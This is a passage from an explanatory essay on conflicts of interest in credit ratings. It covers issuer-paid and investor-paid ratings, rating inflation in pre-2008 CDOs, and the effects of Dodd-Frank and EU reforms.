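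Baghai and Becker think their estimate is probably too low. Disclosure may already have restrained the agencies, and payments in a single year do not capture a long commercial relationship. The agencies also provided these services through separate subsidiaries, which evidently did not remove the problem. However, Baghai and Becker mention that Alexander Butler and Kimberly Cornaggia found no clear link between the fee for a rating and the rating in a sample of American bonds, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

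### Loans that cost more after a downgrade

Some companies have loans whose interest rate depends on their credit rating. In February 2005 the Walt Disney Company arranged to borrow up to $2.25 billion on such terms. It would pay 13 basis points over a standard market rate with an S&P rating of A+ or A, 14 at A−, and 30 at BBB− or below. A downgrade from A+ to A would not have changed its interest on this loan, but one from A to A− would have added up to $225,000 a year.

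Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, used this kind of variation to study whether agencies avoid downgrades that would raise their clients' interest payments, looking at the $900 billion market for loans priced only on ratings. The median cost of a downgrade was $520,000 a year, which is small for a large company but well above the usual fee for rating a bond. When the cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade each quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a fall of 26% from the average. Agencies were also slower to make the downgrades that did come. They were more reluctant to downgrade when their own rating determined the interest rate, particularly if the client was potentially profitable.

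The pattern does not seem to come from companies' inside knowledge of their own prospects. A company that expects its finances to improve may accept a steep penalty for a downgrade because it doubts it will ever pay, which could produce the same pattern without any favouritism. But the terms are fixed when the loan begins, and Herpfer and Maturana found the effect even when they compared different times within the life of a single loan. They also found it when they left out the first two years, after which any inside knowledge the company had at the start should have lost most of its value. Companies facing costlier downgrades did not go on to perform better than others. Rating shopping cannot explain the pattern either, because the downgrades come after the issuer has chosen its agencies.

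Herpfer and Maturana also tested whether these companies were better at hiding bad news. They looked at a collapse in commodity prices, which publicly hurt certain borrowers, and found the same reluctance to downgrade. Each of their tests leaves room for another explanation, but it is hard to think of one that explains all the results.

The banks that made the loans seem to have known about the problem. They charged interest margins about 6% higher when the average cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They were also more likely to sell these loans, and sold them sooner. The funds that bought them demanded much less compensation for the same risk. The banks and funds match the sophisticated and trusting investors in the model by Bolton and colleagues, but here the sophisticated investors can also pass the risk to the trusting ones.

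The agencies' reluctance stayed much the same from 2001 to 2016 and did not weaken after S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over their earlier ratings of mortgage securities. The agencies had blamed the failures of those ratings on the securities' complexity. But corporate loans are much simpler to judge, and investors had decades of experience with corporate ratings.

### When investors pay

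Investor-paid ratings are not always stricter or more accurate than issuer-paid ones, which suggests that issuers' money is not the whole problem. The best-known American agency that charges investors is Egan-Jones, which sells ratings of public bonds to subscribers. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared its ratings with those of S&P and Fitch, which issuers pay. S&P's ratings were both stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient and at best equally accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but it also reversed its rating changes more often.

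Capital rules can give investors a reason to want inflated ratings, although Skreta and Veldkamp's model implies that they otherwise have little. Insurance companies own more than 30% of American investment-grade corporate bonds. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) describes rules under which an insurer needed $0.40 of capital for every $100 of bonds rated A− or higher, $1.30 for bonds in the BBB range and $4.60 for those in the BB range. Insurers also want high yields, like the fund managers whom Coffee describes.

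A generous rating from a third agency could lower an insurer's capital requirement. Suppose Moody's rated a bond just inside investment grade and S&P rated it just outside. With two ratings, the rules used the lower one, so the insurer would need $4.60 of capital per $100. With three, they used the second lowest, so a high rating from Egan-Jones would mean that Moody's rating counted instead, and the requirement would drop to $1.30.

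Fazeli examined ratings from mid-2013 to late 2015 and found that Egan-Jones gave better ratings to bonds with higher yields. He ranked bonds by yield within each capital category and allowed for the issuer's finances and the bond's terms. Among 768 ratings of newly issued bonds in the three safest categories, the odds of a better rating were nearly three times as high for the highest-yielding quarter as for the lowest. Moody's ratings showed no such tendency. Since a high yield usually means that investors see more risk, this looks like catering. It could also mean that Egan-Jones was good at finding underpriced bonds, and only later defaults could distinguish between the two explanations.

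Subscribers may also want a particular rating because of positions they already hold. An investor with a long position in a company's debt gains when its price rises, and one with a short position gains when it falls. In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for declaring that it did not know its clients' positions when its staff knew some of them. In at least three cases the information had reached Sean Egan, the firm's founder and main analyst.

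Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li tested how knowing a client's investment position affects ratings, in an experiment they describe in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*. Graduate business students acted as rating analysts. They received the output of a standard rating model and were told that an important client had either a long or a short position in the company. They gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ones when it was short. The bias was smaller when they learned that most of the company's other investors were sophisticated. Professional analysts have careers to protect, so the effect may differ in size for them. But the experiment shows that investors can bias ratings in either direction, whereas issuers almost always want a higher rating.

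### The case for keeping issuer-pays

*Credit Rating Agencies: Sending a Clear Signal* (Mandel 2020, Progressive Policy Institute) defends the present issuer-pays system by pointing to the problems of investor payment. American households directly own less than 7% of corporate bonds and hold most of their exposure through insurers, pension funds and mutual funds. Ratings help those institutions choose bonds, but they also help households and regulators judge how much risk the institutions are taking. If the institutions paid for ratings, they would be paying for the grades on their own portfolios. They might want cautious ratings when they buy, to get a higher yield, and slow downgrades afterwards.

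Mandel adds that issuer-pays lets agencies publish their ratings for free, so anyone can compare them with later events. He also doubts that a regulator could do better by assigning agencies to bonds at random, because an agency that gets work regardless of how good its ratings are has little reason to invest in analysis. Lucas makes the same objection.

Issuer-paid ratings still rank risk well. None of the 186 defaults in Becker and Milbourn's sample involved a company rated AA− or higher three years earlier. Mandel notes that higher grades defaulted less often even among mortgage securities rated by Moody's and S&P in 2006. By 2016, 22% of those in the top grade had defaulted, compared with 82% of those below investment grade. His defence is weaker for these securities, because investors who bought the top grade expected almost no defaults. It is stronger for ordinary corporate debt, because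 the average biases in the Indian and Fitch studies are fractions of a notch, too small to change the broad order of the scale.

Investors can also correct for some bias themselves. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2019) found that corporate bond issuers do shop for ratings, most of all when a bond is complex. Issuers cannot easily suppress a harsh rating from a major agency, but they often delay it until after the bond has been sold. Overrated bonds were more likely to default, but their buyers had demanded higher yields from the start. Mandel takes this as evidence that the bias partly corrects itself. The correction applies to the bond's price, but not to the capital that an insurer must hold against it.

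## Mortgage securities and CDOs before the 2008 crisis

Researchers have measured biases in corporate ratings that are mostly fractions of a notch, but the errors in structured finance before 2008 were far larger. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and estimated that their AAA tranches had, on average, only as much protection against losses as a BBB rating required, which is eight notches lower. The agencies blamed a housing collapse that hardly anyone foresaw, while their critics blamed the banks that paid for the ratings.

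### How home loans became AAA bonds

To turn home loans into bonds, an arranger, usually an investment bank, buys several thousand mortgages and puts them in a company that owns nothing else. The company sells bonds to pay for the loans and passes the homeowners' payments on to the bondholders. The arranger divides the bonds into tranches that take losses in a fixed order. If every bondholder had an equal claim instead, each bond would be about as risky as the average mortgage.

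Suppose a pool holds $100 million of loans. The bottom tranche of $5 million takes the first losses, and a BBB tranche of $3 million takes the next. Tranches rated A and AA make up another $12 million, and the top $80 million is rated AAA. If the loans lose $7 million, the bottom tranche loses everything, the BBB tranche loses $2 million and the others lose nothing. The AAA tranche is safer than the loans behind it because other investors have agreed to take the first $20 million of losses.

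The agency therefore must decide how large the AAA tranche can be. AAA bonds pay the lowest interest, so the arranger wants as many of them as possible. Rating inflation here means approving a AAA tranche when the tranches beneath it are too small to protect it from losses.

BBB tranches had fewer natural buyers, so arrangers created CDOs by collecting these tranches from many mortgage securities, putting them in another company and dividing that company's bonds into new tranches. Other CDOs held company loans or bonds, and a few held tranches of existing CDOs. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst, told a Senate inquiry that structured products almost by definition give rise to new and more complex ones (*Statement of Richard Michalek*). Most of the bonds a CDO issued were rated AAA, even though most of the assets it held were not. According to the 2009 draft of Griffin and Tang's paper,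 AAA tranches made up 84.1% of the rated value of the CDOs in its sample, compared with 11.6% for corporate bonds.

Spreading the risk can justify some of this. Suppose a CDO holds 20 BBB tranches of equal size, each with a 5% chance of paying nothing and a 95% chance of paying in full. If they fail independently, the chance that six or more fail is about 0.03%. Fitch's standard for a AAA tranche allowed a 0.08% chance of default over seven years. The CDO's safest 75% of bonds could therefore be rated AAA, because the other 25% would absorb the first five failures. But if the 20 tranches are perfectly correlated, each still has a 5% chance of failing, but they all fail together, so none of the CDO's bonds should be rated AAA.

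Thin mortgage tranches are especially likely to fail together. In the example above, the BBB tranche is intact if pool losses are 5% and worthless if they reach 8%. A nationwide fall in house prices could push losses in many pools through that range at once.

The agencies estimated these risks with computer models that simulated defaults among the CDO's assets thousands of times, using assumed default probabilities and correlations. From the simulations, they calculated the loss that the assets would exceed only as rarely as the AAA standard allowed. If that loss was 30%, at most 70% of the CDO could be AAA. The AAA tranche then had to survive a loss of that size in a separate analysis of cash flows. Finally, a committee of analysts set the rating and could depart from the model's result.

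### Why arrangers had so much influence

Figures that Bolton and colleagues cite suggest that a few banks arranged most of these securities. These banks kept returning to the rating agencies with new ones, so an analyst who refused one deal risked losing later ones too.

Arrangers could also swap a CDO's assets and resize its tranches until it got the ratings they wanted, whereas a manufacturer can't rebuild its factories to suit a rating model. The agencies gave arrangers free access to their rating software, so arrangers often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. They could aim for the largest tranche that would get a AAA rating, or look for assets whose risks the model understated.

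*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) explains that an arranger who disliked a rating could pay a small fee to end the contract and keep the rating hidden. The arranger could also choose what to tell one agency about the other's preliminary view. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's team for CDOs of mortgage securities, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse only one especially doubtful deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

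Banks also influenced which analysts rated their deals. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how two banks asked Moody's to replace its analyst Michalek on their future deals. A team leader at a third bank, Goldman Sachs, made a similar request while praising his thoroughness. A senior Moody's manager confirmed that she had removed analysts after banks complained, but said she did it to protect the analysts from abuse.

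In a March 2007 email quoted in Risk.net's *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*, Moody's chief executive, Ray McDaniel, complained that the market penalised quality by giving work to the agency that demanded the least protection for its highest rating. He also set his team leaders targets for both rating quality and market share.

### Adjustments beyond the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang obtained data from one of the three large rating agencies on CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including the results of the agency's model. On average, the model supported a AAA rating for 63.4% of a CDO, and the agency approved one for 75.5%. Griffin and Tang call this difference the adjustment. It averaged 12.1% of the CDO over the whole period and 18.2% in 2007, and it was positive for 84% of CDOs.

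An adjustment could be justified if a CDO had an experienced manager, insurance against losses or a cash reserve that the model did not include. But these features explained almost none of the variation in adjustments. The best predictor of a large adjustment was a low result from the model. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest results, the model supported an average AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth with the highest results, it added almost nothing. AAA tranches were therefore similar in size whatever the CDOs contained.

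Part of that pattern would appear even if analysts were only correcting random errors in the model, since a result that is too low needs an upward correction. But the agency later downgraded CDOs with larger adjustments more severely, which should not have happened if the corrections had been right. An adjustment larger by 10% of the CDO was associated with 21% to 38% higher odds of a deeper downgrade, depending on what else Griffin and Tang controlled for.

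The agency also departed from its published default standards. Until April 2007, more than nine in ten of its AAA tranches met only the standard for AA. From then on, the agency applied the published standard to new CDOs but kept monitoring older ones by the looser standard. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. The departure enlarged the average AAA tranche by only 2.7% of the CDO. For tranches rated BBB or lower, the standard the agency used was, if anything, stricter than the published one, so the departure may have been a mistake rather than a favour to arrangers.

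### The surveillance team's estimates

At a large agency, one team rated new CDOs and dealt with the arrangers, while a surveillance team monitored the CDOs afterwards. The teams used the same model, but each chose its own assumptions. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang compared the two teams' assumptions for 355 CDOs that the surveillance team reported on within 180 days of the rating.

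The surveillance team was more pessimistic, using default correlations that were 14.9% higher on average. It judged the assets to be at least one notch worse than the ratings team had in 36.8% of CDOs, and at least one notch better in only 9.9%. CDOs often kept buying assets after the agency rated them, so their assets might have become riskier. But the gap also appeared in CDOs that had already bought nearly all their assets, and in those issued before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007. The difference in correlations was about as large when the second report came within three months of the first as when it came later.

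The surveillance team also proved more accurate, because the CDOs whose correlations it raised the most later suffered worse downgrades. By the team's figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test for that rating. Griffin and Tang conclude that the agency seems to have ignored this information. They checked that the agency had not already downgraded those tranches before the first surveillance report. This shows that the ratings conflicted with the team's figures, but not how long the agency took to respond.

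The difference between the teams was consistent but fairly small. In an earlier draft of the paper, Griffin and Tang calculated that strictly applying the surveillance figures would have cut the average AAA share from 67.5% to 66.0%. The adjustments beyond the model enlarged AAA tranches far more. The comparison also cannot reveal errors both teams made.

### Shopping or catering?

If arrangers shopped among agencies that kept to their standards, a CDO with two AAA ratings should have been safer than a CDO with one, because a second honest agency had agreed with the first. A missing second rating might mean that another agency had refused to rate the CDO AAA. If agencies catered to arrangers, a second AAA rating would have added little or no reassurance.

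Griffin and colleagues studied 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Investors seem to have trusted the second rating, since they accepted yields 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points lower when both Moody's and S&P had rated a CDO. The lower yield on an average AAA tranche was worth about $1.5 million to the seller, three times the usual fee for a rating.

The investors were wrong. For CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies, the odds of an "event of default", such as a missed interest payment, were only 28% to 37% as high as for CDOs rated by both. A CDO's legal terms define these events, so an agency could not hide them by delaying a downgrade.

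This is strong evidence against pure shopping, but weaker evidence for catering. Only 11.1% of the CDOs were rated by just one of the two agencies. CDOs rated by both did as well as those or slightly better until 2005, and did worse only among CDOs issued in 2006 and 2007, when most of the money was raised. Arrangers may also have sought second ratings for weaker CDOs because investors needed more reassurance to buy them.

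The agencies' adjustments are more direct evidence. Griffin and colleagues collected both agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. The default probabilities differed by an average of 30%, and the correlations by 57%. Yet among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA ratings to 96.3% by value.

When Moody's and S&P's models supported different AAA shares for the same CDO, the agency with the lower result made adjustments that helped close the gap. For every 10 percentage points by which Moody's model supported a larger share, S&P added about 7 points to its own model's result. When S&P's model supported the larger share, Moody's added 3.5 points for every 10. An honest agency that applied its own published methods would have had no reason to be more generous because its rival's assumptions were more lenient.

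Larger adjustments by either agency predicted worse downgrades. This is evidence against one possible innocent explanation, that S&P's analysts knew things their own model missed but Moody's model happened to capture. Adjustments based on such knowledge should have made the ratings more accurate. When S&P had originally judged a CDO's assets to be riskier than Moody's had, it also tended to downgrade the CDO further. The agencies appear to have set aside their disagreements to get the CDOs sold, and acted on them afterwards.

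S&P's adjustments also moved towards Moody's result when Moody's model was stricter. Catering explains this less well, because competition for business should only push ratings upwards. Griffin and colleagues suggest that arrangers usually designed AAA tranches to fit Moody's model, leaving some smaller than S&P would have allowed. The final sizes were indeed closer to Moody's model, differing from it by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 8.4 for S&P's.

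Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz had earlier found evidence for ratings shopping. Their main result, which Ichimura (2009) summarises in *Benmelech and Dlugosz The Credit Rating Crisis*, was that tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008 and had more severe downgrades. The theory of shopping predicts that tranches without a second rating will do worse.

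Griffin and colleagues point out that they studied CDOs' own tranches, whereas Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the securities inside 534 CDOs. Benmelech and Dlugosz's data also stop before many of the worst downgrades. When Griffin and colleagues repeated their test using only CDOs of mortgage and other asset-backed securities, they again found that two ratings were no sign of safety. Both results could be true. An arranger with a weak mortgage security may have settled for the only agency willing to give it the desired rating, while both agencies gave the desired ratings to the CDOs that later bought such securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz doubted that shopping had caused the collapse, since most of their tranches had two or three ratings. The threat of shopping may have mattered more, because an agency has little reason to cater to an arranger who can't go elsewhere.

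### Better ratings for better clients

If agencies inflate ratings to win future business, they should be most generous to the issuers that bring them the most business. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan tested this in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012), comparing mortgage securities from large and small issuers between 2000 and 2006. According to Griffin and colleagues' summary, large issuers received more favourable ratings and their securities performed worse afterwards. Investors had demanded higher yields on these securities from the start, so they were at least partly aware of the risk. By contrast, Griffin and colleagues found no sign that CDO yields reflected the agencies' adjustments. Investors could identify a security's issuer much more easily than they could tell how far an agency had departed from its model.

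Large issuers may simply have sold different kinds of loans. Matthias Efing and Harald Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, addressed this by measuring how much business each issuer gave each agency. They controlled for many measures of credit risk and lasting differences between issuers, and found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. This favouritism was stronger for very complex deals and during the credit boom. An issuer's size or skill cannot easily explain the better ratings, because the same issuer may be an important client of one agency and a minor one of another.

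### What the bankers and analysts wrote

The analysts' emails sometimes show what they were thinking, which statistics can't. The exhibits of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations include an S&P email from May 2004 about a large mortgage deal, arranged by the Japanese bank Mizuho, that S&P had just lost to Moody's. According to the email, quoted in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, S&P had required at least 10% more protection against losses than Moody's. The writer wanted S&P to address the difference before the next deal. In another email that year, S&P staff arranged to discuss changing the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets because of "the ongoing threat of losing deals".

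These emails show analysts considering looser criteria for commercial reasons, but don't prove that S&P adopted them. The evidence is clearer for concessions to bankers who complained or threatened to leave. In May 2005 a banker at Nomura told S&P that he would rather not drop it from his next deal, and asked it to review its decision. The analysts hesitated, then recommended approval along the lines he had proposed. In February 2007 a banker at Chase complained that Moody's was going to rate a deal three notches below another agency's rating. A Moody's manager replied that a colleague was looking into changes to his methodology that should help.

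Analysts often granted an exception "for this deal only", and bankers then cited it as a precedent, which made the next exception harder to refuse. Standards can slip a long way like this without anyone deciding to abandon them. In August 2006, for example, a Morgan Stanley banker asked S&P for a period in which he could choose between an old model and a new one, because the agency had allowed this once before.

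In early April 2007, S&P analysts were working on a UBS CDO called Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1. A senior director had already written that such deals were unlikely to perform. One tranche kept failing the cash-flow test by a hundredth of a percentage point, until an analyst found a mistake that had made the test too harsh, and the CDO passed. S&P rated three of its nine tranches AAA, and by January 2010 all nine tranches were in default. The analyst was right to correct the mistake, but a team that stops looking for errors once a deal passes will tend to find more of the errors that hurt its client than of those that help it.

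Investigators chose these emails from a huge archive, so the emails cannot show how common such concessions were. In October 2008, S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. According to Griffin and Tang, the SEC had examined more than two million emails.

### Honest error about house prices

The agencies had little data on how these loans would perform if house prices fell. Most of their subprime data came from after the mid-1990s, when prices were rising, and many of the riskier kinds of loan were new. A former Moody's manager compared this to using a century of Antarctic weather records to forecast the weather in Hawaii.

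The models also assumed too little correlation between mortgage securities, a mistake an agency could have made no matter who paid it. Richard Gugliada, the former head of S&P's CDO group, told Senate investigators that S&P had set the correlation at 40 on a scale of 100. He thought it should have been 80 or 90, much closer to the case in which all 20 tranches fail together. Luo and Tang tested a "frailty" model, which allows for a hidden common factor that can raise many borrowers' risk of default at once. With adequate historical data, this model would have reduced the amount of AAA CDO securities by 12% on average.

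Bad loans probably account for more of the losses than the adjustments do. In *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, Barnett-Hart (2009) studied 735 CDOs of asset-backed securities and concluded that they did badly mainly because they contained low-quality assets from 2006 and 2007, although the choice of underwriter also mattered. Griffin and Tang's figures are consistent with this. The adjustments averaged 16.0% in CDOs of company loans and 8.1% in CDOs of asset-backed securities, yet by July 2009 the agency had downgraded 30.0% of the AAA tranches in the first group and 78.6% in the second. If client pressure on the adjustments had caused most of the damage, the company-loan CDOs should have fared worse.

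Honest error can therefore explain why so many ratings failed together, but not why some were more generous than others. A mistaken belief about house prices doesn't explain why S&P approved larger AAA tranches when Moody's assumptions were more lenient, why the team that dealt with arrangers was more optimistic than colleagues using the same model, or why an agency's best clients got better ratings.

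The models' errors were partly connected to the agencies' commercial interests. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006. S&P did buy data, but said it yielded nothing useful for the model before 2006. An equation based on one early purchase had predicted fewer defaults on adjustable-rate loans than on fixed-rate ones, which S&P did not believe. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, disputed this account. He testified that his analysts had developed better methods, but that S&P did not fund their use. S&P often had 92% or more of the market, so a better model would not have brought in more revenue.

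S&P could even have lost business by improving its model. In a 2005 email quoted in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Frank Parisi, one of its research directors, wrote that S&P could have released a new version of the model months earlier if it had not needed to "massage" its figures for subprime and Alt-A loans to protect its market share. (Alt-A loans fell between prime and subprime in quality.) S&P may have made its original mistake about house prices honestly, but it had a commercial reason to be slow to correct it.

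## The reforms after 2008 and what ratings did next

In July 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which broadly overhauled financial regulation and left the SEC to write most of the detailed rules for rating agencies. The European Union rewrote its own rules between 2009 and 2013. Neither set of reforms stopped issuers from choosing and paying the agencies, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) still describes issuers as the usual payers. Most of the reforms tried to make a lenient rating easier to detect or more expensive to give.

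### Shared data, published records and a wall around analysts

The SEC had acted first. In late 2009 it amended Rule 17g-5, its rule on agencies' conflicts of interest. An arranger that hires an agency to rate a structured security must now post the data it gives that agency on a password-protected website, where other officially recognised agencies can use it to produce their own ratings. An agency that lost a deal for being too strict could publish its stricter rating anyway. But nobody would pay for that rating, and it would annoy an arranger who might hire the agency next time. By the end of 2012 the SEC was considering changes to the programme, according to the law firm Orrick.

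Dodd-Frank required agencies to disclose their methods and the accuracy of their past ratings, and to report every year on their internal controls. The SEC did not finish these rules until 2014. In 2012 it set up an Office of Credit Ratings, whose staff examine the agencies annually. Kane (2020) explained in a speech that examiners can check whether an agency follows its own policies and methods. Examiners might have caught the agency that Griffin and Tang studied, which approved AAA tranches that met only its published standard for AA, but they would not have caught S&P's assumption of low correlation, because it was part of S&P's method.

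Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, objects that the examiners imposed little discipline even though they found numerous failures, many of them in mortgage ratings. Their public reports mostly did not name the agency at fault, so investors could not tell which one to avoid.

The 2014 rules also bar anyone involved in sales or marketing from helping to set ratings or write methods. Moody's would now find it hard to defend the market-share targets it gave its team leaders before the crisis. But analysts can still see which banks bring in the work, and sales staff do not always stay out of rating decisions. In 2022 S&P agreed to pay $20 million to settle SEC charges that its commercial staff had pressured analysts over the rating of a mortgage deal in 2017.

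### Lawsuits, settlements and stricter ratings

Agencies had long argued in American courts that ratings are opinions, which the constitution protects as free speech. An investor who sued had to show that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate. Under Dodd-Frank, the investor needs to show only that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security properly. Even so, Partnoy cites a search of federal court records that found only a handful of complaints against agencies after 2010.

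Section 939G of the act went further by removing rating agencies' exemption from liability as experts. A company selling securities to the public files a registration statement, and experts such as auditors can be liable for errors in work they agree to let the company use there. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) report in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* that the agencies refused to let companies include their ratings, the market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the section for structured products. The section stayed in force for corporate bonds, but the agencies avoided liability there too by keeping their ratings out of the statements.

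Congress also removed the agencies' exemption from Regulation FD, which stops companies from giving private information to selected outsiders. The agencies might therefore have lost access to issuers' internal records. They argued that little would change, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017). Partnoy accuses the SEC of gutting both provisions against the express will of Congress.

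The government had more success with its own cases. In 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P under a 1989 banking law that, as Manns explains in *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform* (2013), nobody had used against a rating agency before. S&P settled with the department and a group of states for $1.375 billion in February 2015. In January 2017, roughly a decade after the ratings in question, Moody's settled for about $864 million, about a quarter more than its 2007 net profit.

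Partnoy thinks the settlements had little impact, which fits what Herpfer and Maturana found for loans whose pricing depends on ratings. Between the signing of Dodd-Frank and January 2017, Moody's shares rose about 355%, compared with 112% for the S&P 500 index. Shareholders evidently did not expect legal liability to cost the company much.

The threat of liability may still have changed corporate ratings, though not in the way Congress wanted. Dimitrov and colleagues compared ratings from before the act with those from July 2010 to May 2012. The odds of a speculative-grade rating were 19% higher after the act, other things being equal. But investors seem to have learned less from each downgrade. Before the act, a bond's price fell by an average of 1.02% after a downgrade, and the company's shares fell by 2.46%. After the act, they fell by 0.65% and 1.25%. Reactions to upgrades stayed the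 same.

They attribute this to the new penalties being one-sided. An agency risks a lawsuit if a company it rated investment-grade defaults, but nobody sues if a company it rated junk survives. An agency unsure which rating a company deserves is therefore safest choosing junk. Prendergast's officials approve too many claims because only refusals draw complaints, whereas lawsuits push rating agencies to be too harsh. The changes were largest in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which is where Moody's and S&P had the most future profit to protect.

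Some of this evidence is weak. Dimitrov and colleagues also report that the odds of a "false warning" rose by a factor of 1.84, but they count any speculative-grade bond that does not default within a year as a false warning. Even among B-rated companies, about 97% do not default within a year, so nearly every junk rating is a false warning by this definition. The share also rises whenever the economy recovers, as it was doing in 2010. The smaller price reactions are more persuasive, although calmer markets could explain part of them. Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for economic conditions, and they found no similar shift in ratings around the 2001 recession in the industries with the largest changes. Partnoy accepts that ratings became less informative but doubts that anyone can isolate the cause.

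If agencies did become too strict, this hurt borrowers. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that low-rated companies cut their borrowing and investment after the act, compared with similar unrated companies.

### Taking ratings out of the rulebook

Section 939A ordered federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules, so that a AAA rating nobody believed would no longer satisfy a regulatory requirement. Regulators replaced the references with general definitions of creditworthiness, required the use of models, or hired firms other than rating agencies to set the standard. Soroushian (2016) notes in *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* that each approach has difficulties.

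Partnoy considers the bank regulators the best example of success. A bank may still look at a rating, but it must consider other evidence and decide for itself that the risk of default is low. Money market funds used to need top short-term ratings for 97% of their holdings. Their boards must now determine that each security "presents minimal credit risks", which includes assessing the issuer's finances and ability to repay in a crisis.

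Many references to ratings survived. Federal law still requires investment-grade ratings from two agencies for some highway loans, and in 2016 the Federal Communications Commission wrote a new rule with a cut-off at BBB−. The act did not touch state law, so insurance regulators could keep using ratings to set capital. Many investors also kept ratings in their own guidelines. In 2015 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, adopted limits that named Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Partnoy calls this reliance "sticky". An investor who drops a familiar letter grade has to find another standard and persuade colleagues and clients to accept it.

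Still, the removal seems to have had some effect. *The Game Changer*, a study of companies with several ratings, found that those near the investment-grade line were less likely to seek a third rating, usually from Fitch, after Dodd-Frank. The third rating also had much less effect on borrowing costs than before when Moody's and S&P put a bond on opposite sides of the line. If third ratings had mainly supplied information, investors should have kept valuing them. Issuers were apparently paying in part for regulatory permission, as with the Canadian agency DBRS in 2003.

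### A second rating in Europe

Since 2013, European law has required issuers of structured securities to obtain and publish ratings from at least two agencies. Agencies must also send their ratings to the European Securities and Markets Authority, which publishes them online.

The two-rating rule should reduce shopping without ending it. An issuer that obtains two ratings and must publish both cannot shop, but one that obtains three can publish the best two. If the agencies' errors have a standard deviation of one notch, the average of those two ratings is still 0.42 notches too high, compared with 0.85 for the single best. The lower of the two is the middle rating of the three, which is right on average, so investors who relied on it could avoid the bias from shopping in this case.

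The 2013 law also introduced rotation, which gives an agency less reason to please a client it will lose anyway. The European Commission had proposed rotation for issuers generally, but the final law applies it only to securities built from earlier securitizations, such as CDOs of mortgage bonds. After four years, an agency must take a break from rating new securities of this kind backed by the same originator's assets. Investors had little interest in such securities after the crisis, so the rule offers little evidence about how rotation works.

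The effects of the two-rating rule are easier to study. Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, collected 12,469 tranches that issuers in seven European countries sold between 1998 and 2018. They measured each tranche's spread, the extra interest over a benchmark rate that investors demanded at the sale. Investors who suspect that an issuer has hidden a bad rating should demand more when a tranche has fewer ratings. Investors who suspect catering should demand more when the agencies agree. The estimated effects on the spread were:

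| Comparison | 1998–2007 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three ratings instead of one | 19% lower | No clear difference |
| Three ratings instead of two | 22% lower | 26% lower |
| Agencies agree instead of disagreeing | 19% higher | No clear difference |

Karimov and colleagues conclude that investors no longer price in catering but still worry about shopping, since a third rating still lowers the spread. Among AAA tranches, a second rating also lowers it. These spreads are evidence of what investors feared, but only weak evidence of whether the ratings were accurate. Honest agencies often agree, and a third opinion has some value to investors even if no issuer is shopping.

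The result for catering is also fragile. In a second test, Karimov and colleagues matched tranches with similar features. Agreement between agencies added 8.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to the spread before 2008 and 8.1 after 2013, and neither figure was statistically significant. In the same test, the spread after 2013 was about 108 basis points higher on tranches with several ratings than on those with one, which contradicts the main results.

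Compliance with the rule was patchy, partly because national authorities are responsible for penalties. In the later period, 438 of the 2,184 tranches (20%) had a rating from only one of the three big agencies, up from 13% before 2008. Some of these may have had a second rating from a smaller agency, but the data do not include smaller agencies' ratings.

Karimov and colleagues do not credit regulation alone, because the crisis could have made issuers and investors more careful anyway. They cite Owlett and Yu, who found that catering had also declined among American CDOs, to which the European two-rating rule did not apply. Vink, Nawas and van Breemen (2019), in *Security design and credit rating risk in the CLO market*, examined 8,931 tranches of CDOs made of company loans. Before the crisis, complex deals were more likely to have ratings from both Moody's and S&P, which they interpret as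 a sign of catering. After the crisis, but before the rule took effect, complex deals were more likely to have only one rating, usually from Moody's, which suggests shopping.

### The board that would have chosen the agency

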